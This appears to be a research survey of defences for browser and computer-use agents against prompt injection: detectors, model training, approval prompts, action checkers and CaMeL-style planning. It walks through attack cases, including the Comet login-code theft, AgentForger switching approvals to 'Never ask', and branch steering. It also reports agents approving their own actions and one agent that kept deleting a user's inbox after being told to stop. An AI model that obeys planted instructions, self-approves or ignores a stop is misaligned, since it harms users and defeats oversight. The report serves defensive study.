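| Cropping or shifting | Changes that work in only one position | Words inside the remaining area | Content at the edges; the software must correct click positions |
| Reading out embedded text for a detector | Legible words and some faint ones | Pixel changes that contain no words | More text to check, so more false alarms |
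| Showing the user the exact image the model receives | Words that appear only after processing | Pixel changes that people can't see | The user's time and attention |

Resizing images as a defence can backfire, because shrinking the Trail of Bits images revealed the instruction hidden in them. Showing the user the shrunken version would have exposed the instruction only if they were present to see it.

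Transforming images, for example by blurring them slightly, causes more problems for a computer-use agent than for a program that only describes photographs, because the agent may need to read a nine-point menu and click a button a few pixels high. Aichberger and colleagues proposed transforming images before they reach the model and adding a verifier to check the agent's actions, but they tested neither. They warned that transformations could reduce the agent's accuracy. Their altered images were already designed to work after the agent resized the screenshot, so resizing alone would not have stopped the attack.

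The attack experiments offer some indirect evidence that transforming screenshots could weaken attacks. Compression and blurring weakened Seip and Hein's images, and moving the image defeated the attack in *AgentHijack*, so shifting the screenshot might have the same effect. But Seip and Hein also showed that an attacker can prepare an image for compression and for several positions, so a transformation probably works best against an attacker who doesn't expect it.

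### What detectors catch

A detector can use more evidence than a fixed cleaning rule because it can assess the purpose of the text. *WAInjectBench* tests 12 detectors on attacks from earlier studies, including the 84 comments and issues from Meta's experiment. The test data contain 991 malicious and 2,707 harmless text samples, and 2,022 malicious and 948 harmless images.

The best single text detector, PromptArmor, uses GPT-4o to check whether a passage contains a malicious instruction. The best single image detector uses GPT-4o for a similar check on pictures. The team also combined five image detectors and counted an alarm from any one of them as an alarm from the whole set. The table shows how often each option raised an alarm. The last row, for harmless content, gives the false-alarm rate.

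| Content | GPT-4o reading the text | GPT-4o viewing the screenshot | Any of five image detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's comments and issues | 60.7% | 92.9% | 100.0% |
| Pop-ups | 0.9% | 75.5% | 84.7% |
| Page containing an altered product picture | n/a | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| Page with subtle pixel changes (*WebInject*) | n/a | 0.0% | 12.8% |
| Harmless text or screenshots | 0.1% | 0.3% | 16.8% |

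The combined detector appears to catch about an eighth of the subtle image attacks. It flagged a larger share of harmless screenshots, so in this test an alarm was not evidence that a page contained such an attack.

One of the five, JailGuard, relies on perturbations being fragile. It makes several altered copies of an image, has a model describe each one, and raises an alarm if the descriptions differ too much. It flagged 5.4% of the *WebInject* screenshots and 5.0% of the harmless ones. The attacker had built the pixel changes for the agent's own model, so they probably didn't affect the descriptions from MiniGPT-4, the small model JailGuard used. Running JailGuard with the agent's own model might give a better result, but would require several extra runs for each screenshot.

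Text detectors also depended on recognising a command. PromptArmor caught 40% of the misleading image captions that contained an explicit instruction and none of those without one. The pop-ups did contain instructions, but the surrounding text obscured them. Another detector, which caught none of the attacks, tells a model to repeat a secret word and ignore the passage that follows. If the model doesn't repeat the word, it has presumably followed instructions in the passage instead, so the detector flags the passage.

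Training a detector on one kind of attack mainly helped it detect that kind. *WAInjectBench* trained a simple classifier on some of Meta's comments, and it caught 90% of the rest of those comments but no text from any other attack.

Chen and colleagues used far more data and newer models. For each page with an injection, they made a copy without it, so a detector couldn't succeed by learning that attacks tend to appear on certain kinds of site. They also trained a small detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, with versions for text and screenshots. They trained the detector to classify each page correctly and to give the attacked page a higher score than its clean copy.

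Half of the 18,350 test pages contained an injection, so it is possible to calculate the share of attacks detected from the published accuracy and false-alarm figures:

| Detector | What it received | Attacks detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | Page source (HTML) | 98% | 1.4% |
| BrowseSafe-Guard | Simplified text (Markdown) | 94% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Page source | 97% | 14.3% |
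| GPT-5.5 | Page source | 98% | 21.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Page source | 80% | 4.0% |
| BrowseSafe-Guard | Screenshot | 93% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Screenshot | 83% | 28.1% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | Screenshot | 25% | 6.7% |

The general-purpose models raised many more false alarms here than GPT-4o did in the earlier study. They had to judge whole pages, which contain many legitimate instructions such as button labels and help text, whereas GPT-4o often judged a single comment. Claude Fable 5.1 also refused to process a quarter or more of the pages. Counting each refusal as an alarm raises its false-alarm rate on page source from 6.5% to 23.6%.

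BrowseSafe-Guard did well and costs about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with at least $18.95 for the leading models. The test probably overstates its performance, because the training and test pages came from the same collection. The selection of pages may also have made the test easier for every detector. An injection from a real website was included only if it triggered an earlier classifier or a keyword search and then received at least four of six votes from three language models. Attacks that no model recognised would therefore be missing. All the injections were text, so the screenshot results don't apply to attacks that alter an image's pixels.

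Detection also depends on the page's format. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS detected 74% of attacks in its best single text format, and 88% when flagging an attack in any of three formats counted as a detection. An agent could check several versions of each page, but it would also get the false alarms from every version.

### When malicious posts are rare

Malicious posts are much rarer in a feed than in a test where half the pages are malicious. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one post in 10,000 is malicious, and that a detector catches 95% of malicious posts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In a million posts, it would flag 95 of the 100 malicious posts and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 95 of its 10,094 alarms, or 0.9%, would be correct.

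In general, if b is the share of posts that are malicious, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate:

P(malicious | flagged) = d·b / (d·b + f·(1 − b))

The next table applies the same hypothetical detector to a million posts at different values of b. The third row uses the share of injections that Riegler and Gautam found on Moltbook in its first days.

| Share of posts that are malicious | Malicious posts flagged | Harmless posts flagged | Share of alarms that are genuine |
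|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 2.2% | 20,900 | 9,780 | 68.1% |
| 50%, as in a balanced test | 475,000 | 5,000 | 99.0% |

In the first row, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01% for half the alarms to be genuine. Otherwise, a person reviewing the alarms would soon stop taking them seriously.

The effect of false alarms depends on what the agent does after one. At a 1% false-alarm rate, an agent that reads 200 harmless posts a day and silently drops flagged ones would lose about two, which the user may never notice. Security news and warnings about prompt injection would be lost more often, because detectors are especially likely to flag them. If the agent stops the whole task at the first alarm, the same rate would interrupt 39% of sessions with 50 harmless posts, assuming false alarms are independent.

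*WAInjectBench* makes the same calculation for its test pages. Its combined text detector raised a false alarm on 2.5% of harmless comments and issues. With an average of 6.7 comments and issues per page, about 15.5% of pages would have at least one false alarm.

Perplexity's data suggest that real detectors face the same problem. The classifier in its deployed agent flagged about 603,000 pages during the collection period. Chen and colleagues added pages that matched suspicious phrases, removed duplicates, and had their three language models vote on the remaining 1.09 million. The vote confirmed an injection on 58,036 pages. Even if the classifier had flagged all of these, the vote would have left roughly nine out of ten of its alarms unconfirmed. Some of those may have been real attacks that the vote missed, and Perplexity may have made its classifier sensitive on purpose.

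### A model can recognise an attack and still obey it

A model that can recognise an injection can still follow it. Chen and colleagues gave 15 models the same attacked pages twice, once asking whether the page contained an injection and once giving an ordinary task. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection during the task, it had flagged that injection in the other test.

Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 19.7% of pages, and GPT-5.5 did so on 2.0%. Another model judged whether the response or actions followed the injection. Under a stricter check, which counted only attacks that reached a defined goal, the original injections succeeded against Sonnet 5 on only 2.1% of tasks. The tests used different selections of pages, but the gap is large enough to suggest that much of the "following" did not achieve the attacker's goal.

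Asking the model separately whether each page contains an attack could help, even if the same model also carries out the user's task. During the task, the agent has to attend to the user's goal, the page and its next action together, and it has not been asked to look for attacks.

### Training models to ignore planted instructions

Developers try to train the agent's model to resist instructions planted in the content it reads. OpenAI uses an automated attacker called GPT-Red to produce such instructions for a model under training. The training strengthens the model's resistance while trying to preserve its ability to finish legitimate tasks, since a model could otherwise resist every injection by refusing to use anything it reads.

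OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks in the company's internal tests, compared with 96.23% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's failure rate of 0.21% is about an eighteenth of Sol's 3.77%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* rightly cautions that such percentages describe attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the chance of a breach in real use. GPT-Red supplied the attacks for both training and testing, so Astra may have learned to resist this attacker better than others.

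The improvement was smaller against attacks that Gray Swan collected across coding, tool use and computer use. With up to 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated success rate was 8.5% against Astra with its safeguards on and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

Another OpenAI test more closely resembles a social network. An agent with a browsing task had access to a simulated message board, where posts encouraged it to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the board's instructions in 52% of trials. Astra interacted with the board in 27% of trials but never followed the instructions. OpenAI repeatedly revised the test to provoke bad behaviour, so 52% isn't an estimate of how often Sol would follow such instructions on a real site. If OpenAI tried out those revisions on Sol, the test may also have been easier for Astra.

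Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the company's newest model as more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5, and the model's *System Card* (2026) reports similar or better results on every injection test it covers. Anthropic also warns there that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions. This presumably refers to situations outside those tests.

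On Gray Swan's benchmark, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% within 15. The test used 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, according to The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026). OpenAI's test of Astra used 1,810 attacks, so Opus 5's 2.0% and Astra's 8.5% aren't directly comparable. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 20.0% in Anthropic's comparison and 27.0% in OpenAI's, which suggests that OpenAI's selection of attacks was harder. Opus 5's rate was a tenth of Sol's on the first set, and Astra's was about a third of Sol's on the second. That favours Opus 5, but only a test of both models on the same attacks could settle which is more resistant.

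Anthropic also separates the model's own resistance from the effect of additional safeguards. The table's figures come from Anthropic for Opus 4.5, VentureBeat for Opus 4.6, and TechFeed and The Space Lab for Opus 5. The Opus 4.6 and Opus 5 tests allowed the model to reason before acting, but whether the Opus 4.5 tests did is unspecified.

| Model and test | What the rate counts | Model alone | With safeguards |
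|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, browser | Attacks that succeeded, with 100 attempts per environment | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | Success on a single attempt | 17.8% | n/a |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | Success by the 200th attempt | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Opus 5, computer use | Attempts that succeeded | 0.54% | n/a |
| Opus 5, browser | Success across 129 scenarios | 3.70% | 0.0% |

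The first row may understate the risk, because 8.0% is the success rate per attack, and the chance that at least one of the 100 attempts in an environment succeeds could be much higher. Opus 4.6's two rows show how much the number of attempts can change the result for the same model.

Much of the protection in the browser tests came from software around the model. According to The Space Lab, the safeguards for Opus 5 are probes that look for injections in what Claude reads and a separate classifier that reviews risky actions before they take place. The zero in the last row therefore applies to Anthropic's own product with those safeguards on, and another company's agent built on the same model may not get the same result.

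Resistance to injections can also decline between model versions. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviews system cards, saw some backsliding in Opus 4.8. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, he suggests that Anthropic probably removed some of the relevant training because it encouraged dishonesty. If he is right, training against injections can have side effects that a test of task performance wouldn't reveal. According to TechFeed, computer-use attacks succeeded on 7.14% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and 0.54% against Opus 5.

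These figures mostly concern written instructions, though in a computer-use test the attacker's words may reach the model as part of a screenshot. OpenAI describes the payloads in Gray Swan's test only as instructions in untrusted content. It does not distinguish words on a page from words in a photograph, or mention adversarial perturbations. Its separate image tests measure whether Astra responds safely to a user's forbidden request, not whether it resists an attacker's instructions.

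A model trained to distrust written commands may not resist such perturbations. Developers can also train it on altered images. Aichberger and colleagues note that this improves resistance, but that attacks keep exposing weaknesses in models that had seemed robust.

### When the attacker can try again

In tests since 2025, defences that stopped nearly all fixed payloads failed much more often when attackers could revise their payloads in response.

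The size of the effect depends on the model and what the attacker wants. Chen and colleagues ran 1,024 tasks against seven models, with up to 64 attempts on each task. The table shows four of these models. "Answer" means the attacker only wanted to alter what the agent told the user, and "change" means the attacker wanted to alter something in an application.

| Model | Original injection | After revision, all goals | After revision, answer | After revision, change |
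|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% | 40.6% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | 81.4% | 28.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% | 96.9% | 83.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95.4% | 97.0% | 91.4% |

Kimi K2 and GPT-5.5 were almost equally resistant to the original injections, so a test with fixed payloads would not have shown most of the difference between them. The seven models did not include Opus 5.5 or Astra.

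The attacker in this experiment had advantages that someone posting on a social network lacks. After each failure, he received a record of what the agent had done, and the agent restarted from the same state. Someone targeting a stranger's agent would get little or no such feedback, but could buy access to the same product and practise on their own account before posting. On 28% of the tasks, the attack eventually succeeded against all seven models, though the payload could differ from model to model.

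## Tests of action confirmation, action checks and limited permissions

A persistent attacker can still mislead models that resist nearly every fixed payload, so developers also need defences that work after a model has obeyed a post. In their account of the Comet attack, Chaikin and Sahib recommended four measures to browser makers:

1. Separate the user's request from the page's contents when sending both to the model, and always treat the page as untrusted.
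2. Check each action the model proposes against the user's request, independently of the model.
3. Require the user's approval for actions that affect security or privacy. The browser should always ask just before it sends an email, for instance.
4. Keep agent browsing apart from ordinary browsing, so that nobody starts it by accident, and give it as few permissions as possible.

They write that these measures could have prevented attacks like theirs, but they didn't test the measures. They also warn that a model can still produce unsafe output even when it receives the request and the page separately. The other three measures are meant to limit the damage when that happens.

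### How a confirmation works

With action confirmation, the agent's software pauses before certain actions and carries them out only if the user approves. The software must first recognise which actions need approval. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes three cases in which Google's Chrome browser asks for confirmation: before its agent opens a site on a fixed list of sensitive ones, such as banks and medical services; before it signs in with a saved password; and before it takes consequential actions, such as buying something or sending a message. Chrome can detect the first case by looking up the site's address in the list, but recognising a consequential action requires judgement, and Parker promises only that the agent "will try to" pause.

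Language models can misclassify an agent's tools. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had a model read tool descriptions and sort the tools by consequence, such as sending, spending or deleting. In a simulation where the user had forbidden one category, the software let through 14% of the tools in that category and blocked 4% of the others. The test deliberately included ambiguous tools, so the error rate on ordinary ones may be lower. Yan still concludes that such sorting isn't reliable enough to serve as a security boundary by itself.

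A confirmation prompt has to show the user enough to judge the action. For a reply on a social network, that means the account, the thread and the exact text. Coding agents often show only a command. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), uninformative prompts played a part in 31 of 290 reports about agents working on people's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script may contain anything.

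It is also safer for the software, rather than the model, to write the description by copying the recipient and the text from the command it is about to carry out. An attacker who has misled the model can influence any description the model writes, so the theft of a login code might appear as "reply to the thread".

Finally, confirmation has to come from the user, because a computer-use agent can click buttons on the screen, including one marked "Allow". *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) reports that text injected into a page can make browser agents authorise access that the user's task didn't mention. The software therefore has to show its own prompt where the agent can't click it.

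### When Comet would have asked

In the Comet attack, the assistant opened the user's Perplexity account page, requested a login code, read the code in the user's Gmail and posted it on Reddit. Chrome's triggers might not have prompted the user at any of the first three steps. Neither Perplexity nor Gmail is a bank or a medical service, though Google could put them on its list. The user was already logged in to Gmail, and the new Perplexity login used an emailed code instead of a saved password. Under a strict reading of Brave's third recommendation, the browser would have asked the user to confirm the second step, because requesting a login code affects security.

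Both sets of rules require the assistant to ask the user for confirmation at the fourth step, before it posts the reply. By then the model had read the login code, but the attacker hadn't received it. The user had asked only for a summary, so a request to publish her email address and the code would have looked odd, and most people would probably have refused.

The confirmation prompt would have been less useful if she had asked the assistant to answer comments for her, because she would have expected requests to post replies. She might have skimmed a long one and missed the code near the end.

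Asking the user to confirm each post also doesn't help if the attacker can get the data out another way. An agent can leak a code by opening a web address that contains it, much as EchoLeak did with an image address. This looks like ordinary browsing to software that checks only for messages and purchases. Chrome therefore has a separate rule that restricts addresses written by the model to known public ones, which Parker describes as deterministic.

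Asking the user before every page visit would cover this route, but an agent may open dozens of pages for one task. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found the opposite extreme in the remote browser of ChatGPT's agent mode, where users had no way to approve or deny actions. The agent opened Gmail there without asking, though ChatGPT needed permission to do the same outside that browser.

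Actions that are harmless on their own, such as reading a code in Gmail and replying on Reddit, can also combine into a theft. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes an approval screen that links each request to the agent's earlier actions and shows their combined consequences. In the Comet case, such a screen could have shown the user that the code in the reply came from her inbox.

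### What people do when the prompt appears

The largest published figures on approval come from coding. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so approving nearly all of them doesn't prove that people were careless. Users did reject 39% of the plans Claude presented, but people can reject a plan simply because they prefer a different solution.

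An experiment in the same report provides better evidence. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work with the agent, and partway through each session it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose and may have paid less attention than usual, but they also knew that someone was evaluating them, though not for what. Anthropic published the result to explain why it was replacing these prompts with an automated check. For these reasons, 13.6% isn't a good estimate for someone reviewing a Reddit reply, but the decline over a session would matter to anyone who had to approve dozens of replies.

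Yan's study is closer to everyday use. Its 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group had to approve every action, a second saw only those a model had flagged, and a third began by setting its own rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action. The table shows how often participants approved an unrequested action when the software asked them.

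| Unrequested action | Asked every time | Asked when a model flagged it | Asked under the user's own rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 7 of 34 (21%) | 13 of 44 (30%) | 15 of 31 (48%) |
| Read private messages | 12 of 34 (35%) | 19 of 44 (43%) | 17 of 23 (74%) |
| Read recent bank transactions | 12 of 34 (35%) | 18 of 44 (41%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 30 of 34 (88%) | 37 of 44 (84%) | 31 of 31 (100%) |
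| All seven actions | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The model flagged all seven actions, so the failures in the second group happened because people approved what they saw. In the third group, participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and later approved two-thirds of the requests. Some of the strictest people don't appear in the last column because they had chosen "never". That could explain part of the high rate for private messages, but not much of the rate for public posts, where 31 of 35 participants had chosen "ask".

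The simulated assistant was overstepping in ways that might have seemed helpful, not carrying out an attack, and nobody's real account was at risk, so the 21% doesn't measure how many people would publish their own login code. But an attacker can also try to make a request look helpful, and people who had asked for travel help approved a surprising amount of access to their private messages.

People who check more carefully can still miss the problem. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) observed 36 participants overseeing coding agents. The participants ran tests and inspected the results but didn't produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about as confident on tasks where they missed defects as on other tasks. In *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), reviewers of agent-written code approved more over time while writing 28% fewer comments. The paper interprets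 this mainly as habituation, though it can't rule out that reviewers had good reason to trust the agents more.

Adding more confirmation prompts can therefore make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reports that, with a reviewer who tires, safety was highest when the system sent only some actions for review. For a social-media agent, this suggests reserving confirmation prompts for unusual replies, such as those containing links or private data. The software would have to recognise those replies correctly.

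### When nobody is there to answer

An agent that checks its feed every half hour will often need approval while its owner is asleep. The software can wait, refuse the action or go ahead without approval. Google's Jules did the last of these when it approved its own plan after a short delay, which defeats the purpose of asking.

Claude Code has a stricter rule for unattended work. If its automated check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in total, it normally prompts the user, but when it runs without a user interface, it ends the process. An agent that answers comments could save its replies as drafts for the owner to read in the morning, which would keep the protection but delay the conversation. However, an owner who finds 40 drafts may approve them as casually as the testers approved commands.

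A model may not follow an instruction to ask before acting, whereas software can enforce the confirmation. Yan cites a case in which a safety researcher instructed an open-source agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to.

### Who can turn the prompts off

Even if the software enforces the setting, an attacker may be able to change it. Zenity Labs did this in a 2026 demonstration called AgentForger, which targeted ChatGPT Workspace Agents, a tool companies use to automate office work (The Decoder, *One tampered ChatGPT link could spawn a rogue AI agent*). The victim clicked a tampered link while logged in to ChatGPT. The link opened the page for building a new agent and supplied the attacker's instructions, which the page submitted automatically.

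The builder then created an agent that could use the victim's existing connections to services such as Outlook, Slack and Google Drive. On the attacker's instructions, the builder set every permission for reading, writing and deleting to "Never ask". It also added 12 hourly schedules, staggered so that the agent checked the victim's inbox every five minutes for orders from the attacker. The agent carried out these orders and emailed back the results. In the tests, it sent out database credentials it had found in Slack and wrote to colleagues from the victim's Teams account.

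Creating the agent took one click, so this step wasn't zero-click, but the later runs required nothing from the victim. Confirmation would have interrupted them, but the attacker had turned it off before the first run. Zenity Labs reported the flaw on June 4, 2026, and OpenAI fixed it four days later by removing the part of the web address that carried the instructions.

That fix closed this route, but the more general problem was that the instructions used to build the agent could also change its approval settings. A developer can prevent this by letting only the user relax those settings, on a screen that no model can operate. Anthropic's automated check uses a weaker measure, a rule against agents changing their own permission settings.

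Users can also misunderstand a setting that nobody has tampered with. Michael and Roesner found that the Claude chatbot sometimes approved actions itself under "Needs approval", including creating an email draft. An unsent draft does little harm, but users had reason to expect Claude to ask first. The only other settings were to always allow the action or to block it.

### Having another model check the action

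An automated check isn't subject to fatigue and can run at night. Chrome uses the User Alignment Critic, a separate Gemini model that approves or rejects each action the agent proposes. It receives information about the action but none of the untrusted page content, so a post can't give it instructions directly. If it rejects an action, the agent has to plan again and can return control to the user after repeated failures.

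Chrome's design also limits which websites the agent can read and which it can click or type on, based on what the task requires. These limits might have been more useful than a prompt in the Comet attack, because summarising a Reddit page doesn't require Perplexity or Gmail, so the assistant would have failed at the first step. Parker writes that the first version tracked only one set of sites, which the agent could both read and act on, so that Google could see how the limits affected real tasks.

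Neither Parker nor Berschadski (2026, *Future Mode Part 2*) reports how many attacks these measures stop. Berschadski writes that the critic vetoes a hijacked action "instantly", but this describes the behavior Google intended, not a test result.

Another checker, AgentSentinel (Hu et al., 2025), combines fixed rules with a language model that audits a computer-use agent's actions. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026) argues that an attacker can also poison the auditor. This is less of a problem if the auditor can't read the attacker's text, as in Chrome.

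Anthropic has published error rates for its own check. The check reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but neither the web pages nor the agent's explanations, so a misled agent's reasoning can't influence it. In Anthropic's first tests, the check blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that its agents had actually attempted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. On 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, the check missed 5.7%. When it missed an action, it had usually identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a request to "clean up" some work doesn't authorise every possible deletion.

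By August 2026, the check blocked 937 (89%) of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers. The testers caught only six of the commands it missed.

Those commands didn't come from attackers' posts. Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection in 72 scenarios, with ten attempts at each. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Agent | Without the automated check | With it |
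|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with three recent Claude models (average) | 0.09% | 0% |
| OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The Claude models had resisted almost every attack without the check, so the zero is limited evidence that the check helps. OpenAI's results are better evidence that a check can help, since its own version cut the success rate by about two-thirds. They are weaker evidence about which company's agent is safer, because the testers had developed the attacks against an older Claude model and used their own browser connection, without the safeguards in either company's browser extension.

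An agent that the user has asked to answer comments would be harder to check, because posting a reply fits the request. A checker would need to read the thread to determine whether a link in the reply came from the user's notes or from a stranger who wants it spread, but reading the thread can expose the checker to the stranger's instructions.

### Fixing the plan before the agent reads anything

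CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, is meant to avoid this problem by recording where each piece of information came from. It uses two language models and a conventional program called an interpreter (*CaMeLoT*, 2026).

Suppose a user asks the agent to send her friend Maria the name of the café that Tom recommended in the comments:

1. The planning model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program to fetch the comments, find the café in Tom's comment and send its name to Maria.
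2. The interpreter runs this program and fetches the comments.
3. A second, quarantined model reads the comments and returns the café's name. It has no tools, and its answer doesn't go back to the planning model.
4. The interpreter stores the name with labels that record its source and who may read it.
5. Before sending the message, the interpreter checks the action and the labels against a policy, which allows or denies it.

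Another comment might contain an instruction for the agent to forward the user's private messages. Even if the quarantined model follows it, the model can only return text, which the interpreter treats as the name of a café. The program has no step for reading private messages, so none are forwarded. This protection doesn't depend on either model detecting the attack.

The attacker could still cause Maria to receive a false name or a scam link. The labels are meant to limit this kind of damage. A policy could block links that came from strangers' comments, or block private information from going to anyone not allowed to read it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts this with a sandbox that permits email. The sandbox can't distinguish a legitimate email from a plausible one containing stolen data, whereas CaMeL can take into account where the data came from.

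Planning in advance makes the agent less flexible. The planning model has to anticipate everything before the agent has seen a page, and it can't base its next steps on what the agent reads. The design therefore doesn't suit a request to do whatever a landlord's email asks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) predicts that this loss of flexibility will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

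### The cost on a real screen

CaMeL's original tests gave the agent tools with clear functions, such as sending an email. A computer-use agent instead clicks on points on a screen, and the planning model can't predict where a button will be or whether a cookie notice will cover it. To handle this, Foerster and colleagues had the planning model write a program with many branches. At each step, a quarantined vision-language model describes the screen or locates a button, a check compares the description with the expected screen, and the interpreter follows the matching branch.

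These programs averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five tool calls and four branches for CaMeL's plans in its original type of test. The protected agent used about 1.9 times as many tokens as an unprotected one.

Foerster and colleagues tested it on tasks from OSWorld. The table gives their results for three sets of tasks, which appear to be the tasks each agent had solved without protection.

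| Agent carrying out the plan | Tasks in the set | Solved with one plan | Solved by at least one of five plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 60 | 25 (42%) | 39 (65%) |
| OpenCUA-32B | 76 | 22 (29%) | 48 (63%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 109 | 31 (28%) | 62 (57%) |

The paper's main claim is that its design keeps up to 57% of the performance of frontier models. That figure allows five attempts and assumes someone can pick out the successful one. With a single attempt, the design kept 28% on the same tasks, which is closer to what a user would experience. The unprotected Claude agent was also weaker than usual, because the researchers stopped it after 15 steps to save time and money. These models date from 2025, and performance depended mostly on the planning model, so the design might do considerably better with newer models.

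An attacker can deceive the model that reads the screen even when the agent's plan is fixed. The researchers put a fake cookie notice in an advertisement. The plan included closing any cookie notice, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and went to the attacker's site. They also altered an advertisement's pixels so that the vision-language model returned the wrong place to click. They call this "branch steering", because the attacker can't add an action but can influence which of the planned ones the agent takes. Policies based on labels help less here, because a click's coordinates don't show whether it will close a notice or buy something.

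Two extra safeguards, comparing the screenshot with the page's code and asking a second model, didn't reliably stop these attacks. However, the attacker in these tests knew the task and could roughly predict the plan.

The same weakness could affect an agent on a forum. *Secure-CUA* (2026) describes an attack on this design in which the user asks the agent to upvote a particular post. The attacker's text, disguised as a moderator's notice, is meant to make the vision-language model return the position of a different button, so that the unchanged plan downvotes someone else's post.

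Masking can remove much of this influence. The system in *Untrusted Content Masking* replaces strangers' content with labelled placeholders before the agent sees the page. According to *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026), the agent can learn about the hidden content only through a quarantined model that answers in fixed forms, such as yes or no, a number or a date. This could work for an agent that counts how many replies mention a problem, but it is of little use to someone who wants to know what her friends wrote.

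### Three agents, and what protects each

Meta's Rule of Two allows an unsupervised agent to do at most two of three things: read untrusted content, access private data or sensitive systems, and make changes or communicate externally. In Meta's example, an email assistant could comply by reading only messages from trusted senders, working without private data, or requiring a person to check each draft before it is sent.

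The table applies the main defences to three social-media agents.

| Defence | Read-only summariser | Agent that replies to posts | Agent with mail and payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action confirmation | Has almost nothing to confirm | Useful for a few replies, weaker for dozens | Needed for every payment and outgoing message |
| Automated action check | Can stop visits to unrelated sites | Can stop unrelated actions, but may miss a bad reply | Can stop many unrequested transfers and messages |
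| Plan fixed in advance | Prevents added actions, but not a false summary | Can fix the thread and account, but not all the wording | Can keep a post from choosing the payee |
| Rule of Two | Met if the agent has no private data | Requires supervision if the user's account counts as sensitive | Requires supervision or separate sessions |

Limiting the summariser's access provides most of the protection, and the safest version reads public posts without logging in. But many people will want it to log in so that it can read their own feed, and it may then have access to private messages too. The developer can still prevent it from posting, loading outside images or opening addresses that the model has written. An attack could still make the summary misleading. Meta states that its rule doesn't cover such misinformation, and no confirmation prompt would reveal it.

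The agent that replies needs to read strangers' posts and write under the user's name, so the developer can't remove either ability. But the developer can withhold the user's private messages and account settings, limit how often the agent posts, and require approval for any reply containing a link. A hijacked agent could still write something embarrassing, but it couldn't leak the messages or change the account's email address. If the user approves each reply, the attack is no longer zero-click, though Yan's study suggests that users would sometimes approve a reply they shouldn't.

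The agent with mail and payments has all three of Meta's properties. The simplest protection is to have it read the feed in one session and handle mail and money in another. But if it carries a summary from the first session into the second, the summary may contain the attacker's words. Meta describes a one-way switch, in which an agent uses the open internet, then loses its ability to communicate before it gets access to internal systems. Such an agent could compare a public offer with the user's bank balance but couldn't then pay for anything.

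For payments, the software should show the user the payee and the amount, taken directly from the transaction, and should enforce a spending limit that the model can't change. These protections have to cover every way of paying, including requests to a shop's own assistant, which Zenity used to get around the purchase block in Atlas. Fixed rules are hard to write for the whole web. *Secure and Efficient Access Control for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (2025) presents a system that permits actions according to their context, but acknowledges that the variety of websites limits how well this works.

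A fixed plan can guarantee that the agent pays only someone the user named. It can't do so if she asks the agent to buy a concert ticket from whoever offers one in the comments, because the payee then has to come from a stranger's post. For a task like that, the user has to check the seller herself before she approves the payment.
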